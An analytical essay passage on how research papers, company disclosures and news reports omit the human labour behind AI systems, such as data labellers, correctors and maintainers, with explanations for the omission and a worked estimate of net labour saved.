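Researchers who publish work done with agents have to decide what to claim as their own. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), a coding agent did the programming for eleven experiments. The paper compares the agent's abilities to those of a research assistant and predicts that human assistants will be valued less for programming and more for higher-level contributions. It leaves people responsible for monitoring what the agent does on their machines and for any false claims.

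*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its acknowledgement says that agents wrote, changed and ran the training code in more than 220 experiments, and that the technical content, results and arguments are the authors' own. Both claims can be true if the authors wrote the program that directs the agents, interpreted the results and checked the records. Forsythe's builders would probably have said that whoever wrote the training code had done the work. But the acknowledgement responds to a publisher's policy on AI-generated content, so it naturally focuses on what the humans are responsible for.

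The argument over how much credit a program can take goes back to at least 1989, when Peter Slezak held that BACON, a program said to make scientific discoveries by itself, had produced results free of social influence. Critics replied, as Engdahl recounts, that its programmers had set it up, supplied some of the data, and decided which of its outputs counted as discoveries.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers "without research input from people". People had given it an instruction document and two "skills" (reusable sets of instructions). In development runs, the kind of research it did also changed with the one or two sentences that set the research area. Without those sentences, the agent would presumably still have found a question, but of another kind. It is therefore fair to say that the AI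 formulated the question, though people influenced it. The paper reports both the agent's independence and the effect of those sentences in the same paragraph of its conclusion.

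## What do research papers, company documents and news reports leave out?

Omissions are easier to measure in published accounts than in conversation because anyone can recheck the text. Researchers have measured them in machine-learning papers and in the disclosures of large AI companies, and more loosely in press photographs. But a count of omissions doesn't show how many are erasure, which depends on whether the missing work bears on what the author claims.

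### Who labelled the data?

Two studies led by R. Stuart Geiger at the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether researchers who train software on human labels explain where the labels came from. Geiger, Yu and colleagues read 164 papers about classifying Twitter posts, for example to detect hate speech, for *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019). Most came from an online repository where researchers can post work before peer review. In 74 of the 164 papers, the researchers had obtained new labels from people.

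The study was itself a labelling project. Each week, five students independently read the same papers and answered a fixed set of questions about them. They met to discuss disagreements, and Geiger settled any that remained. At least two team members then rechecked every paper. On average, everyone gave the same answer to a question 67% of the time in the first round and 85% in the second.

In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) applied much the same method to a random sample of 200 papers published from 2013 to 2018 in many fields, including medicine, linguistics and ecology. Of these, 45 used new human labels. The table shows how often the papers in each study's sample gave no information.

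| Missing information | Twitter papers (74) | Papers from many fields (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Who labelled the data | 24% | 42% |
| What instructions the labellers had | 47% | 49% |
| What training the labellers had | 85% | 84% |
| What the labellers received for their work | All 11 papers that used crowdworkers | 69% |
| How far labellers agreed, if several labelled the same items | 30% of 37 papers | 50% of 6 papers |

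The 69% of papers that didn't mention pay understates how much was left out. Of the 14 papers in the later study that did mention it, the authors labelled the data themselves in ten, and the other four used volunteers or people who were explicitly unpaid. None of the 45 papers reported paying a labeller, although it seems unlikely that all the labelling was done for free.

Some authors didn't even mention that people had made the labels. The later study found 103 papers that used human labels, either new or existing, but for 40 of these the study's team had to infer from context that people had made them. A medical paper might, for instance, take diagnoses from patients' records without mentioning that a doctor had made them.

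Leaving out the labellers matters because researchers usually measure accuracy against the labels. Suppose a program for detecting hate speech gives the same answer as one labeller on 90% of posts, but a second labeller would agree with the first on only 80%. The program may have learned the first labeller's habits rather than how to recognise hate speech. A reader told only that the program is 90% accurate would have no reason to suspect this.

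The origin of the labels can change what a program detects. Geiger and colleagues describe a paper in which researchers claimed to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. The pictures of criminals were police mugshots, and the others came from a professional networking site. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argued that the program was probably detecting smiles, since people smile in profile pictures but seldom in mugshots.

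Some gaps in the table are less serious. Pay has little bearing on a claim about accuracy, unless it was so low that labellers rushed. It would matter more to a claim that the method was cheap. The missing details about training may also be harmless. Geiger and colleagues were not very concerned about them, because many labelling tasks probably need no special training. The most important gaps, by the definition of erasure used here, are therefore those about who labelled the data and how much the labellers agreed.

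The samples are small, especially in the later study. If its 45 papers are typical, the true share that don't identify the labellers could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 57%. The finding that three papers out of six reported agreement is based on too few papers to reliably estimate how often researchers do so. Geiger and colleagues could also answer fewer of the relevant questions from conference papers (31% on average) than from journal articles (53%). They suggest this may be because conference papers are shorter and go through only one round of review.

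These studies predate ChatGPT and the professionals who now write rubrics, so their percentages describe past practice. The 2024 comparison of interviews and articles in software engineering supports the same conclusion. But it recorded only whether authors mentioned labelling, not whether they identified the labellers, so it can't show whether reporting has improved since Geiger's studies.

### What companies disclose about data workers

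Large AI companies publish long technical reports about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 of these companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, with one point for each adequate answer. A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model, the kind behind most chatbots. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies then had a chance to object. The models assessed, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, are now well out of date.

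Three of the questions are about data workers. One covers a company's five largest sources of new human-made data, another covers the instructions it gave the people who made the data, and the third covers how it pays these workers, where they live and what labour protections they have. The three belong to a group of twelve questions on how companies acquire their data, and the average score for the group was 31%.

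Each company's group score puts limits on how many of the three questions about data workers it can have answered. IBM earned all twelve points, so it must have answered all three. AI21 Labs earned eleven, so it answered at least two. OpenAI earned one point, so it answered at most one question, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI answered none. The scores in between are less informative. Anthropic's three points, for example, might all be for data workers or all for something else.

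A company can also be open about data labour without describing any workers. In the 2024 edition of the index, several companies newly disclosed that they used no human labour to produce their training data. This may be accurate but still misleading, because a company that trains its model on another model's output needs no annotators of its own but still benefits from the people who rated the other model's answers.

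The companies' average score on all 100 questions was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Some of the fall is probably due to changes in the index, because only nine questions stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. But the share of companies that agreed to prepare a report on themselves also fell, from 74% of those contacted in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For six of the companies that didn't prepare a report, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent, and may have missed some information.

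*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had a separate category for data labour, but the 2025 edition combines it with questions about web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data. Any difference between the two averages would mostly reflect this change in questions, so it is unclear whether companies have become more secretive about data workers in particular.

Companies are also secretive about matters unrelated to labour. Their average score was 26% on computing power and energy, and 15% on the size and composition of their data. Their silence about annotators may therefore be part of a general reluctance to reveal how they build models. However, SOMO reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which human annotation services they had used.

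Even a perfect score would leave out much of the work, because none of the 100 questions covers how many people produced the data, how many hours they spent on it, or the customers' staff who install and correct the system. IBM disclosed that its model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, but an outsider can't tell how much of that was wages. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, put its costs at $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development. That leaves almost nothing for data, so Writer may have spent very little on it or counted it under another heading.

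Disclosure laws could fill some of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues report that the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties to follow a year later, and expect them to make companies more open about data. But the summary covers the data rather than the people who produced it, so a developer could presumably comply without revealing who rated the model's answers or what they earned. The code of practice that accompanies the Act encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation, but doesn't require it.

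California's law on training data, AB 2013, has a similar gap. It requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their datasets, including the types of labels, but not to identify the people who applied them.

### Photographs of robots

News reports don't follow a fixed format, so it is harder to decide what is missing from them. *Discarded Labor*, by Spektor and colleagues, examines the pictures in American news articles about automation in airport cleaning and recycling. The team searched a newspaper database for articles published between September 2015 and September 2020, and selected 80 relevant articles with 179 images from more than a thousand results. They grouped the images by content, sometimes placing the same image in several groups.

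Executives often appeared in portraits, neatly dressed and gesturing towards a machine. Robots appeared alone, like products in a catalogue, and some of these pictures were computer renderings. Workers usually appeared in front of an enormous pile of rubbish that seemed too much for them. The team hardly ever found a worker and a new machine in the same picture, except in a couple of images of people holding devices such as thermometers or disinfectant sprayers. The articles almost never quoted workers directly.

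Spektor and colleagues argue that these pictures make the machines seem independent. This is plausible, because someone who has seen only a robot on an empty floor has no reason to think of the cleaner who restarts it and mops up after it. They also point out that press photographers normally try to include people, so a picture of a machine alone is a deliberate choice. But the newspaper may not have made that choice, since renderings usually come from the manufacturer and one of the pictures of executives came from a public relations company.

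The study is weaker as a measurement. It doesn't report how many of the 179 images fell into each group, so robots could have appeared alone in 30 of them or in 130. A photograph also contains no definite claim that a reader could check. An article about a robot's new sensors could reasonably show only the robot, but one promoting the robot as a way to get a cleaner airport with fewer staff would need to mention the people who look after it. Judging which omissions were erasure would require looking at each picture alongside its article.

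When the researchers published the study, they had not yet heard much from workers. They had finished only the first phase of their interviews, with eleven people at the airport and the recycling plant, mostly managers and administrators, and had added 14 hours of observation. The first interviews were remote because the pandemic had limited visits. Reporters may have had the same difficulty in 2020, but that wouldn't explain the articles from 2016.

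These 80 articles don't show that journalism in general hides the work behind AI. They cover cleaning and recycling, which are a small part of the news about AI, and the sample ends two years before ChatGPT was released. Other reporters have put workers at the centre of their stories. Much of what outsiders know about Mercor's contractors and the people who reviewed Amazon's shopping videos comes from journalists, because the companies had disclosed little.

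News stories about workers can still credit someone else for what the workers did. Spektor and colleagues cite the experience of Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, who designed Turkopticon, a browser add-on that lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk review the people who hire them. Journalists wrote as if the designers had rescued the workers, which undervalued the contribution of the workers who wrote the reviews that made the tool useful.

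### Collaborator or tool?

A phrase can also affect who seems to have done the work. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023), Sarkar, a computer scientist at Cambridge and University College London, objects to describing the use of AI as collaboration. The phrase "human-AI collaboration" was spreading quickly among researchers, and by December 2022 Google Scholar listed more than 2,250 papers containing it.

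Sarkar starts from the meaning of "collaborate", which is to labour together. With most software, he says, it is fairly clear who laboured. Adobe's programmers get credit for Photoshop, and a designer who uses it gets credit for her poster. AI involves a third party, the people who labelled the data, whose judgements the system reproduces. If a designer says she collaborated with an AI, she gives the machine credit that belongs partly to them.

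Sarkar compares this to the history of the pecan. An enslaved gardener in Louisiana, known only as Antoine, worked out how to graft pecan trees and developed a nut with a shell thin enough to crack by hand. A later owner of the plantation exhibited the nuts at the 1876 Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia, where they won an award. Sarkar acknowledges that data annotation is nowhere near as cruel as slavery, but he argues that people can enjoy a product for generations without knowing whose skill produced it.

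Sarkar argues that annotators make deliberate judgements for a particular system, so their work is not an interchangeable input like the electricity that runs the programmer's computer. The disagreements over toxic comments support him, since different annotators would have produced a different model. The founder of Infolks, an Indian labelling company, compared annotators to the thousands of labourers who built the Burj Khalifa, the skyscraper in Dubai. He said that the engineer gets the credit and the labourers are satisfied with their pay. Sarkar doubts that this arrangement is fair to the builders.

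Sarkar proposes calling AI a tool or an instrument, but this doesn't follow from his argument. If the problem is that people overlook a third party, "tool" has the same problem, because it suggests only a toolmaker and a user. People who hear that a carpenter used a hammer rarely think about the miners who dug the iron. The wholesale company could write that a clerk "collaborates with AI" or "uses an AI tool" to read invoices, and both sentences would omit the labellers. Adding "trained on invoices that contractors labelled by hand" to either one would help the labellers more than changing the verb.

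There is also a case for keeping "collaboration". Sarkar himself accepts that researchers adopted it with good intentions, as an alternative to stories in which machines replace people. It reminds readers that somebody is working alongside the system, whereas "our AI reads 10,000 invoices a month" leaves that person out. It also fits the way many people now work with agents, which, unlike a hammer, plan their own steps, report back and receive corrections.

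Sarkar also rejected the phrase because, he argued, AI does not behave like a human collaborator. He said language models learned only from text and so couldn't connect words to the world, although he expected this to change. That argument is weaker now that models work with images and sound, control robots, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. But more capable models still depend on the people who labelled their data, so his complaint about credit applies however capable the model is.

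Sarkar offers no evidence about what readers infer from the wording, so how much it affects them is an open question. An experiment could give two groups descriptions of a product that differ only in whether they call it a "collaborator" or a "tool", then ask both groups to list everyone whose work the product needed. If hardly anyone in either group mentioned labellers, the choice between the words would matter much less than he thinks.

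Designers already try to build AI systems that can explain their decisions to users. In *Explaining the ghosts*, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) propose that these explanations also include the people who label data and maintain the system, for example with a map of everyone involved. They haven't tested this, and they leave open who would draw the maps and whether the idea would work better as a set of guidelines. A user who wants to know why the system refused her a loan might not read the part about annotators.

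### Missing credit and missing labour

People who complain that an account leaves out human contributions may also have a different group in mind. Suppose an AI company publishes a computer-checked proof that one of its models found for a theorem in mathematical physics. Outside experts accept the proof but object that the company hasn't properly credited the earlier human work it builds on.

This complaint is about scholarly credit. Researchers expect later authors to cite their published results, and specialists can notice when a citation is missing. In principle, the company could easily fix the omission by adding the references and explaining which ideas were new.

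The people who write and grade examples for an AI company usually have no publication to cite, and many have signed agreements not to discuss the work. An expert in the subject could read the whole proof without noticing that they were missing. A complete bibliography would still leave them out, and a complete list of the company's contractors would leave out the physicists and mathematicians whose ideas the proof used, so correcting one omission does not correct the other.

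The two omissions also matter for different claims. To judge how original the AI's proof is, readers need to know what earlier researchers had already worked out. The contribution of data workers matters more to claims about how the model learned mathematics, such as the claim that it learned without human teachers. Neither omission casts doubt on the proof itself, because a computer has checked its steps. In the papers that Geiger and colleagues examined, by contrast, a reader who doesn't know who made the labels can't tell whether the reported accuracy means anything.

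## Why is the work left out?

Geiger and colleagues counted the papers that didn't identify the labellers, but the count doesn't show why the authors left them out. Researchers have proposed several explanations. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions about who will leave out which work, and when, so researchers can test them against one another.

### Low status

One explanation is that people don't regard certain tasks as real work. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2025) takes this idea from Star and Strauss. An occupation gains recognition when people describe its methods and the problems that only its members can solve. Otherwise, outsiders may doubt that it is an occupation. Online platforms add to the doubt by calling the people who supply their data "participants", "contributors" or "guests".

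*The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) applies the idea to Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Irani had followed for four years as a researcher and as a co-designer of Turkopticon. She argues that the marketplace divides people into innovators, who write code, and menial workers, who do the tedious tasks the code depends on. Jeff Howe, who wrote an otherwise admiring book about crowdsourcing, called these tasks "dull, brainless" and illustrated a blog post about them with a typing primate. As a precedent, Irani points to the early twentieth century, when a "computer" was a skilled person, almost always a woman, who did calculations for male scientists and engineers. Some of these women later programmed the first electronic machines, but historians largely left them out.

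*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) observes the same contrast in AI, where leading researchers are celebrities while annotators remain anonymous. It adds that people regard annotation as unskilled, although good annotation is slow and expensive. For *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), Gray asked people who hired workers online what they knew about those workers. The answers ranged from "I don't know" to "Why would I want to know that!?", which suggests indifference more than secrecy. Low status can also belong to the task rather than the person doing it, as with the expert-system builders who didn't count their own meetings as work.

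Low status is presumably not the main reason the work is left out, since developers would then be eager to name the doctors and lawyers who now write rubrics for them. The data companies advertise these people's qualifications, but Mercor's secrecy rules apply to lawyers too. Lawyers have high status, so the silence about their work must have another cause.

### Software is worth more than staff

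Irani describes an industry panel at which the head of a crowdsourcing start-up wondered whether he ran a labour business or a software business. An investor replied that software "has a higher multiplier in the market" and that he had hoped he was investing in a technology company. Investors multiply a figure such as annual revenue by this number to estimate what a company is worth. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would be worth $20 million with a multiplier of two and $80 million with a multiplier of eight. Its founder therefore has a financial incentive to talk about the software rather than the labour.

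Investors have a sensible reason to pay more for a software company than for a labour company, because the software company can serve another customer at little extra cost, while the labour company has to pay for more hours. They are mistaken only if they think a company needs fewer hours of work than it does. In the interview *Difference Work*, Irani and Sengul-Jones discuss how hiding labour helps start-ups get high valuations. Irani recalls that a crowdsourcing executive on a panel with her wrote "NO CONTROVERSY" in his notebook. The interview remark and the notebook entry show that some people in the industry had a motive to hide labour, but not how many acted on it or how much money it made them.

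The writer Astra Taylor coined the word *fauxtomation* for this kind of exaggeration, which she defines as hiding human labour to make machines seem smarter than they are (quoted in Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks*). In *The Automation Charade* (2018), she gives the example of McDonald's touchscreen kiosks. Ed Rensi, a former chief executive, presented them as replacements for workers who had campaigned for a $15 minimum wage. But in the company's own video, Taylor saw customers entering the orders that cashiers used to enter, while employees stood by to help and carried meals to the tables.

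Taylor thinks employers gain from the exaggeration even if they have nothing to sell to investors, because staff who believe a machine could replace them are less likely to ask for a raise. She also writes that fauxtomation by definition "aims to disguise the real character of the work". That fits her example of social media moderation, since users never see the moderators who remove violent images. It fits the kiosks less well, since customers know they are doing the typing.

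Critics of the AI companies attribute similar motives to them. In an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni describes a "Wizard of Oz effect". She suggests that fully describing the human feedback behind a chatbot might spoil the illusion of an intelligent machine. Companies can also avoid awkward questions by leaving the work out. BI Norwegian Business School's *How artificial is artificial intelligence, really?* (2022) gives the example of home assistants such as Amazon Echo, whose owners often didn't know that contractors listened to some of their recordings.

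Outsiders can only guess at companies' motives for leaving workers out, so it helps to look at when companies do mention them. *Lifting the curtain* (Newlands, 2021) describes how vendors that sell AI as an online service regularly hide the people who prepare data, check results or impersonate the software. But some systems need further training at the client's site, and the client has to do part of it. The vendor must then "lift the curtain" and explain what the AI can't do, while still promoting it as remarkable. Neither the work's low status nor ignorance of it would explain why the same vendor is silent with one client and frank with another. Newlands relied on existing literature and case studies rather than a count of sales pitches, so it is unclear how regular the pattern is.

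Amazon's advertising fits the commercial explanation. Silva reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon tells customers of its human-review service that they can draw on more than 500,000 independent contractors. Companies readily mention workers when the workers are what they are selling. The explanation would be weaker if vendors also hid their staff from customers who would pay extra for a human check.

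### Contractors and confidentiality

Silva's research for the Dutch organisation SOMO links Amazon to 18 data-work companies and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. With so many intermediaries, accounts of AI can omit the workers without anyone lying. The person who writes a developer's press release may know only that the company buys data, while the vendor knows who made the data but may not know which product it went into. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency GIZ, describes these supply chains in Asia and Africa as fragmented and opaque.

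The workers themselves often know the least about what their work is for. In a passage published by Nonprofit Quarterly, the writer Phil Jones compares them with people in other long supply chains. Someone sewing in Bangladesh may not know which company her work serves, but she knows that she is making clothes. Someone who labels a few hundred image fragments may have no idea what they are for, so she can hardly tell anyone that she helped build a particular product.

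Confidentiality agreements also stop workers from describing what they did, even when their purpose is innocent, such as protecting a customer's medical records or an unreleased product. Amazon's cloud business checks whether staff at the data vendors it recommends sign such agreements, but Silva found no indication that it checks their working conditions. Outsourcing also gives companies a defence in court, where Google and Meta have argued that the vendors, not they, were responsible as employers.

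But these arrangements can't explain why so many of the papers in Geiger's studies left out the labellers' instructions, which in most cases the researchers had presumably written themselves. A fairer test would compare how a company's reports treat annotators on its own payroll and contractors who do the same job. If the reports ignored both groups equally, subcontracting would matter less than critics suppose.

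### Answers that look like computation

A programmer can hire people on Mechanical Turk with a few lines of code and get their answers back in the program or a spreadsheet. The programmer sees only each answer, the time it took and the worker's ID code. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, presented the service in 2006 as "human-as-a-service".

Irani connects this design to the ordinary training of programmers. They learn to use a function without asking how it works, because nobody could write a large program otherwise. When a person does the function's work, the same habit makes it easy to forget her. An Amazon vice-president gave Irani other reasons for showing employers so little about the workers. According to the vice-president, employers have fewer decisions to make and can't discriminate by race or gender against workers they can't see.

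Customers see even less of the work than programmers do. Gray and Suri illustrate this with an invented example of a real service. Sam, an Uber driver, shaves off his beard, and the software suspends his account because his morning selfie no longer matches the photograph on file. In Hyderabad, Ayesha compares the two pictures while a timer runs down, recognises his eyes and dimples, and clicks "okay". Sam arrives on time, and neither he nor his passenger knows that another person was involved. Gray and Suri estimate that one in every 100 American pickups involved such a check, or about 13,000 a day.

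Designers sometimes hide the people doing the work on purpose. Irani was a designer at Google, where software couldn't always tell whether an advertisement linked to pornography or alcohol, so workers in India checked the doubtful ones. She had to design the page that told waiting advertisers Google was checking their link, without revealing that people were doing it. Her account concerns one product and comes from one former employee, but it describes instructions she was given, which makes it much better evidence of concealment than a critic's guess about a company's motives.

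A company could easily test how much the interface matters by adding the words "A person checked this photo" to half of its results, then asking customers to describe how the service works. If both groups left the person out of their descriptions, labels of this kind would achieve little.

### Work that is supposed to disappear

Accounts of AI may leave out human work partly because it is seen as temporary. When Gray and Suri began their research in 2013, they found that the engineers who built services on crowd work assumed the workers would no longer be needed "once the AI got things right". The robotics company Willow Garage used Mechanical Turk workers to help its "autonomous" robots clean houses, and its researchers said this could help "bridge the gap" until AI could handle everyday objects.

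Gray and Suri reply that the last mile, the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do, keeps moving. They call this the "paradox of automation's last mile". A company gives a task to software, and people deal with the cases it can't handle. Their answers help to train a better version, which handles most of those cases. Customers and engineers then want something more ambitious, the software fails in new ways, and the company needs people again. The need for such jobs persists, though each one is temporary. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) similarly conclude that small online tasks are a structural part of making AI and won't vanish when the technology matures.

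Developments since 2019 support the argument that AI's need for human labour changes rather than ends. Justin, one of the workers in *Ghost Work*, had to search the web to find out what a camelback couch was before he could label pictures of one. Today's models need little help identifying couches, but developers now pay lawyers to write rubrics for legal memos. If a developer leaves out this year's data workers because they will soon be gone, it will probably still hire others next year.

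But Gray and Suri also write that the desire to eliminate human labour "always" generates new tasks for people, which history cannot establish. The argument also doesn't establish how much work there will be or who will get it. The new tasks could take a tenth of the hours the old ones did, and if one of them is reviewing a lease, Justin may not be able to do it. If companies kept launching more ambitious products for several years while the human hours behind them fell towards zero, the paradox would have ended.

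Developers may expect to automate the work without that being the reason they leave it out. To test this, one could ask developers how long they expect to need people, then check whether their papers and product descriptions mention those people. If developers who expect to need people permanently left them out as often as the others did, the expectation of automation would explain little of the omission.

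### Good repairs and silent workers

The better people are at fixing a system's mistakes, the less sign there is that anything went wrong. Roosevelt Forward points out that recycling sorters keep the line running by taking over when a robot jams. A manager who checks only whether the line is running will therefore conclude that the robots work.

The effect can be large. Suppose the invoice reader gets 200 of 10,000 totals wrong in a month, and the clerk catches 190 of them before payment. Suppliers complain about the other ten. A manager who judges by complaints will think the system is wrong on 0.1% of invoices, when the true figure is 2%. If the clerk became more careful and caught 199, the system would seem ten times better, although nobody had improved it. Her holiday would be a good test of how many errors her work hides. If nobody covered for her and complaints stayed at ten, she hadn't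 been catching many.

The clerk could tell her manager about the 190, but workers often have reasons to keep quiet. Irani found experienced workers on Mechanical Turk who taught newcomers and advised employers, without pay, on how to design their tasks. Many needed the money or had to work from home, and worried that employers who got poor results would leave the platform. Employers presumably noticed only that the platform worked well.

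Complaining can also put workers' jobs at risk. Silva cites news reports from September 2025 that workers at the contractor GlobalLogic, who were improving Google's Gemini models, lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. Other workers who hear of such a case may decide it is wiser to say nothing.

Fear can even change the records. Staff who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that scores families from 1 to 20. The score predicts, from government records, how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. According to Kawakami, the agency expected screeners not to disagree with the tool "too often", and screeners feared losing their jobs if they did. Some therefore rationed their disagreements, so the decisions alone show more agreement with the tool than the screeners felt. Judges who use a similar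 tool to assess defendants can ignore it without risking their careers, so fear should distort their records much less. If judges turned out to follow scores they privately rejected just as often as screeners do, fear of losing the job would be the wrong explanation.

### Low status and high hopes

The screeners' case also shows how two of these causes can strengthen each other. Kawakami and four co-authors call the result an *AI failure loop*, in which people overestimate the AI and underestimate the workers.

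In Allegheny County the loop began with managers and developers who didn't understand the screeners' job. The developers asked for the screeners' views only after building the model, in a narrow survey about whether the training was clear. The model predicted what would happen over two years, but the law required screeners to judge whether a child was in immediate danger. When screeners questioned a score, they tended to be told why it was right. Their complaints came to look like proof that they didn't understand algorithms, so their opinion would count for even less when the agency chose its next tool.

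Developers of early decision tools for hospitals didn't consult doctors either, but doctors could ignore the results, and did. After decades of expensive failures, developers began asking doctors what they needed. Home health aides, who care for elderly and disabled people at home, have had no such influence. A 2022 review found only nine studies of technology meant to support them, and in seven of those the aides were one of several groups of users.

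The power to refuse a tool therefore seems to matter more than whether its developers consulted anyone at the start. But Kawakami and colleagues selected social work, home health care and school teaching because they already knew these fields, and all three employ mostly women. They didn't systematically compare these fields with others, such as low-paid jobs done mostly by men. The loop would look less convincing if low-status workers with a strong union, who could refuse bad tools, kept getting them anyway.

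### Heteromation

*Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (Ekbia and Nardi) offers an explanation that covers customers and volunteers as well as employees. It distinguishes automation, which is meant to keep people out of a process, from *heteromation*, which pushes critical tasks onto users, without whom the system wouldn't function. *Automation and Heteromation* (Nardi and Ekbia, 2017) adds that companies profit from this labour and pay little or nothing for it. Its examples include self-checkout, online reviews, citizen science and Mechanical Turk, where it puts earnings at about $2 an hour. *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (Nemer and Sobral, 2025) extends the idea to the annotators and moderators behind current AI.

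The work is left out because its rewards make it feel like something else. In the video game League of Legends, players used to judge reports of other players' bad behaviour, and an algorithm turned their verdicts into punishments. They were doing the company's disciplinary work, but probably thought of it as part of the game. *On the Margins of the Machine* (Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović, 2015) makes the same point about robots that resemble babies or pets. People who help such a robot feel that they are looking after it, and are unlikely to call this labour. Because nobody pays them, it doesn't appear in the company's financial accounts either.

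Heteromation is a broad term that covers both people who rate images to pay the rent and people who enjoy reviewing restaurants, though only the first group is likely to feel exploited. It also does little to explain why the annual report leaves out the invoice clerk, who draws a salary and knows she is at work. The lack of a wage wouldn't explain much if companies credited their unpaid contributors as often as their paid ones.

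### Is anyone hiding it on purpose?

Gray and Suri write that the labour behind apps and AI is "often intentionally hidden". Only some of the explanations predict this. If software is worth more than staff, we would expect companies to hide workers deliberately and selectively, mainly from investors and customers who are paying for automation. Confidentiality agreements are also deliberate, but they may be meant to keep something other than the workers secret.

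Low status, long supply chains, successful repairs and the belief that the work will soon disappear all lead people to leave it out without intending to deceive. Someone who omits the work for one of these reasons should be willing to talk about it when asked, or at least to admit not knowing. Interfaces can hide work innocently, as when programmers habitually ignore what is inside a function, but the instructions for Google's advertising page were not innocent. Workers who hide their own repairs do so on purpose, and the person they mislead may be their manager.

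A company's failure to mention workers is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty by itself. It is more suspicious if the description changes with the audience, as Newlands found, or if somebody ordered the work concealed, as in Irani's case and allegedly at Nate. Commercial motives probably explain a good deal of what companies tell investors and customers. They explain much less about why researchers forget to describe their labellers, or why managers don't know what the clerk does all morning. Those omissions seem more likely to come from the workers' low status and from repairs that work well enough to go unnoticed.

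### Nobody lists the miners

All of this assumes that the omission needs explaining, which a sceptic could deny. A car review doesn't mention the people who mined the iron ore, and no one accuses the reviewer of erasing them. Every product depends on the work of thousands of people. A description that included them all would be unreadable, and readers already know that somebody made the parts. People say that an architect built a museum, or that a surgeon saved a patient, without meaning that either worked alone. One benefit of a modern economy is that a person can buy a pencil without learning about forestry. The sceptic might add that the critics are really worried about low pay, which a longer product description wouldn't raise.

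Much of this is right, for the same reason that the wholesale company could leave out its canteen cook. In the University of Oxford's *The hidden cost of AI* (2024), Mark Graham, a professor there, says that people who buy coffee or shoes have some idea of a plantation or factory worker, but that very few can picture the workers behind AI, because it "presents itself as automated". He doesn't cite a survey, and more people may be able to picture these workers now, because newspapers have written a good deal about data workers since then.

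Graham's remark about automation suggests a better reply, which doesn't depend on what buyers can imagine. Saying that AI does a task usually implies that a person doesn't, so any people who do the work are relevant to the claim. Calling a car comfortable implies nothing about miners, though they would be relevant if the manufacturer advertised the car as made without any mining.

Leaving out work misleads readers when including it would change a claim about autonomy, cost, accuracy or credit. The *relevance test* is to write down what the account states or clearly implies, add the missing work, and ask whether a reader who believed the original would still believe those claims. Adding the miners to the car review would not change what a reader believes about the car, so that omission does not mislead.

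PARO is a furry robot seal for people with dementia. Ekbia and colleagues report that academic papers and demonstrations generally present it as autonomous, and several studies have found that it improves patients' moods. But when other researchers watched it in an American nursing home, patients often ignored it until a member of staff, a relative or another patient encouraged them. Staff also had to put it where it wouldn't compete with the television. The videos on PARO's website showed only successful encounters. PARO does move and respond by itself, and it may benefit patients, but in this nursing home it often needed people's help to engage them. A manager who bought it to employ fewer carers would probably be disappointed.

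Google's advertising page is also misleading about the system's autonomy, if Irani is right that advertisers probably imagined a clever algorithm. A worker in India made the decision about the doubtful links. This may have mattered little to advertisers, who were waiting for an answer either way. An investor who judged Google's software by the page would have been more seriously misled, because the cost of human checks rises with the number of doubtful advertisements.

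Headlines in May 2017 reported that AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, had beaten Ke Jie, the world's best player of the board game Go. They left out the programmers who gave it a definition of winning and the human experts whose games, as Gray and Suri explain, were part of its training data. Adding these people doesn't make the headlines wrong, since the program chose its own moves and Ke Jie lost. But a headline saying that AlphaGo had learned Go without human help would have been false.

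## How does the omission distort estimates of what AI costs and saves?

Leaving out human work distorts claims about cost by an amount that one can calculate. If the wholesale company tells shareholders that its AI has replaced data entry, they will expect the hours that clerks spent typing to be gone. Most of those hours are gone, but people still spend time on the system every month.

The *net labour saved* is the hours a task used to take, minus the hours people now spend on correction, checking and maintenance. Suppose a clerk used to take three minutes to enter an invoice by hand. She now handles 1,200 invoices a month that the model can't read reliably, and a colleague spot-checks 440 of the others.

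| Work | Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by hand, before | 10,000 × 3 minutes | 500 |
| Correction, now | 1,200 × 4 minutes | 80 |
| Spot checks, now | 440 × 1.5 minutes | 11 |
| Upkeep, now | | 60 |
| Net labour saved | 500 − (80 + 11 + 60) | 349 |

The company saves about 70% of the labour. Leaving out the human work would raise the estimate to 100%, and counting the corrections but not the checks and upkeep would put it at 84%. These figures also depend on somebody having timed the work, since people's own estimates of the time they save can be badly wrong.

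Correcting an invoice takes longer than typing an average one did, because the clerk gets the difficult ones. The company now spends 20 more hours a month on those 1,200 invoices than it used to. A manager who timed only the clerk's queue could conclude that the system had slowed the work.

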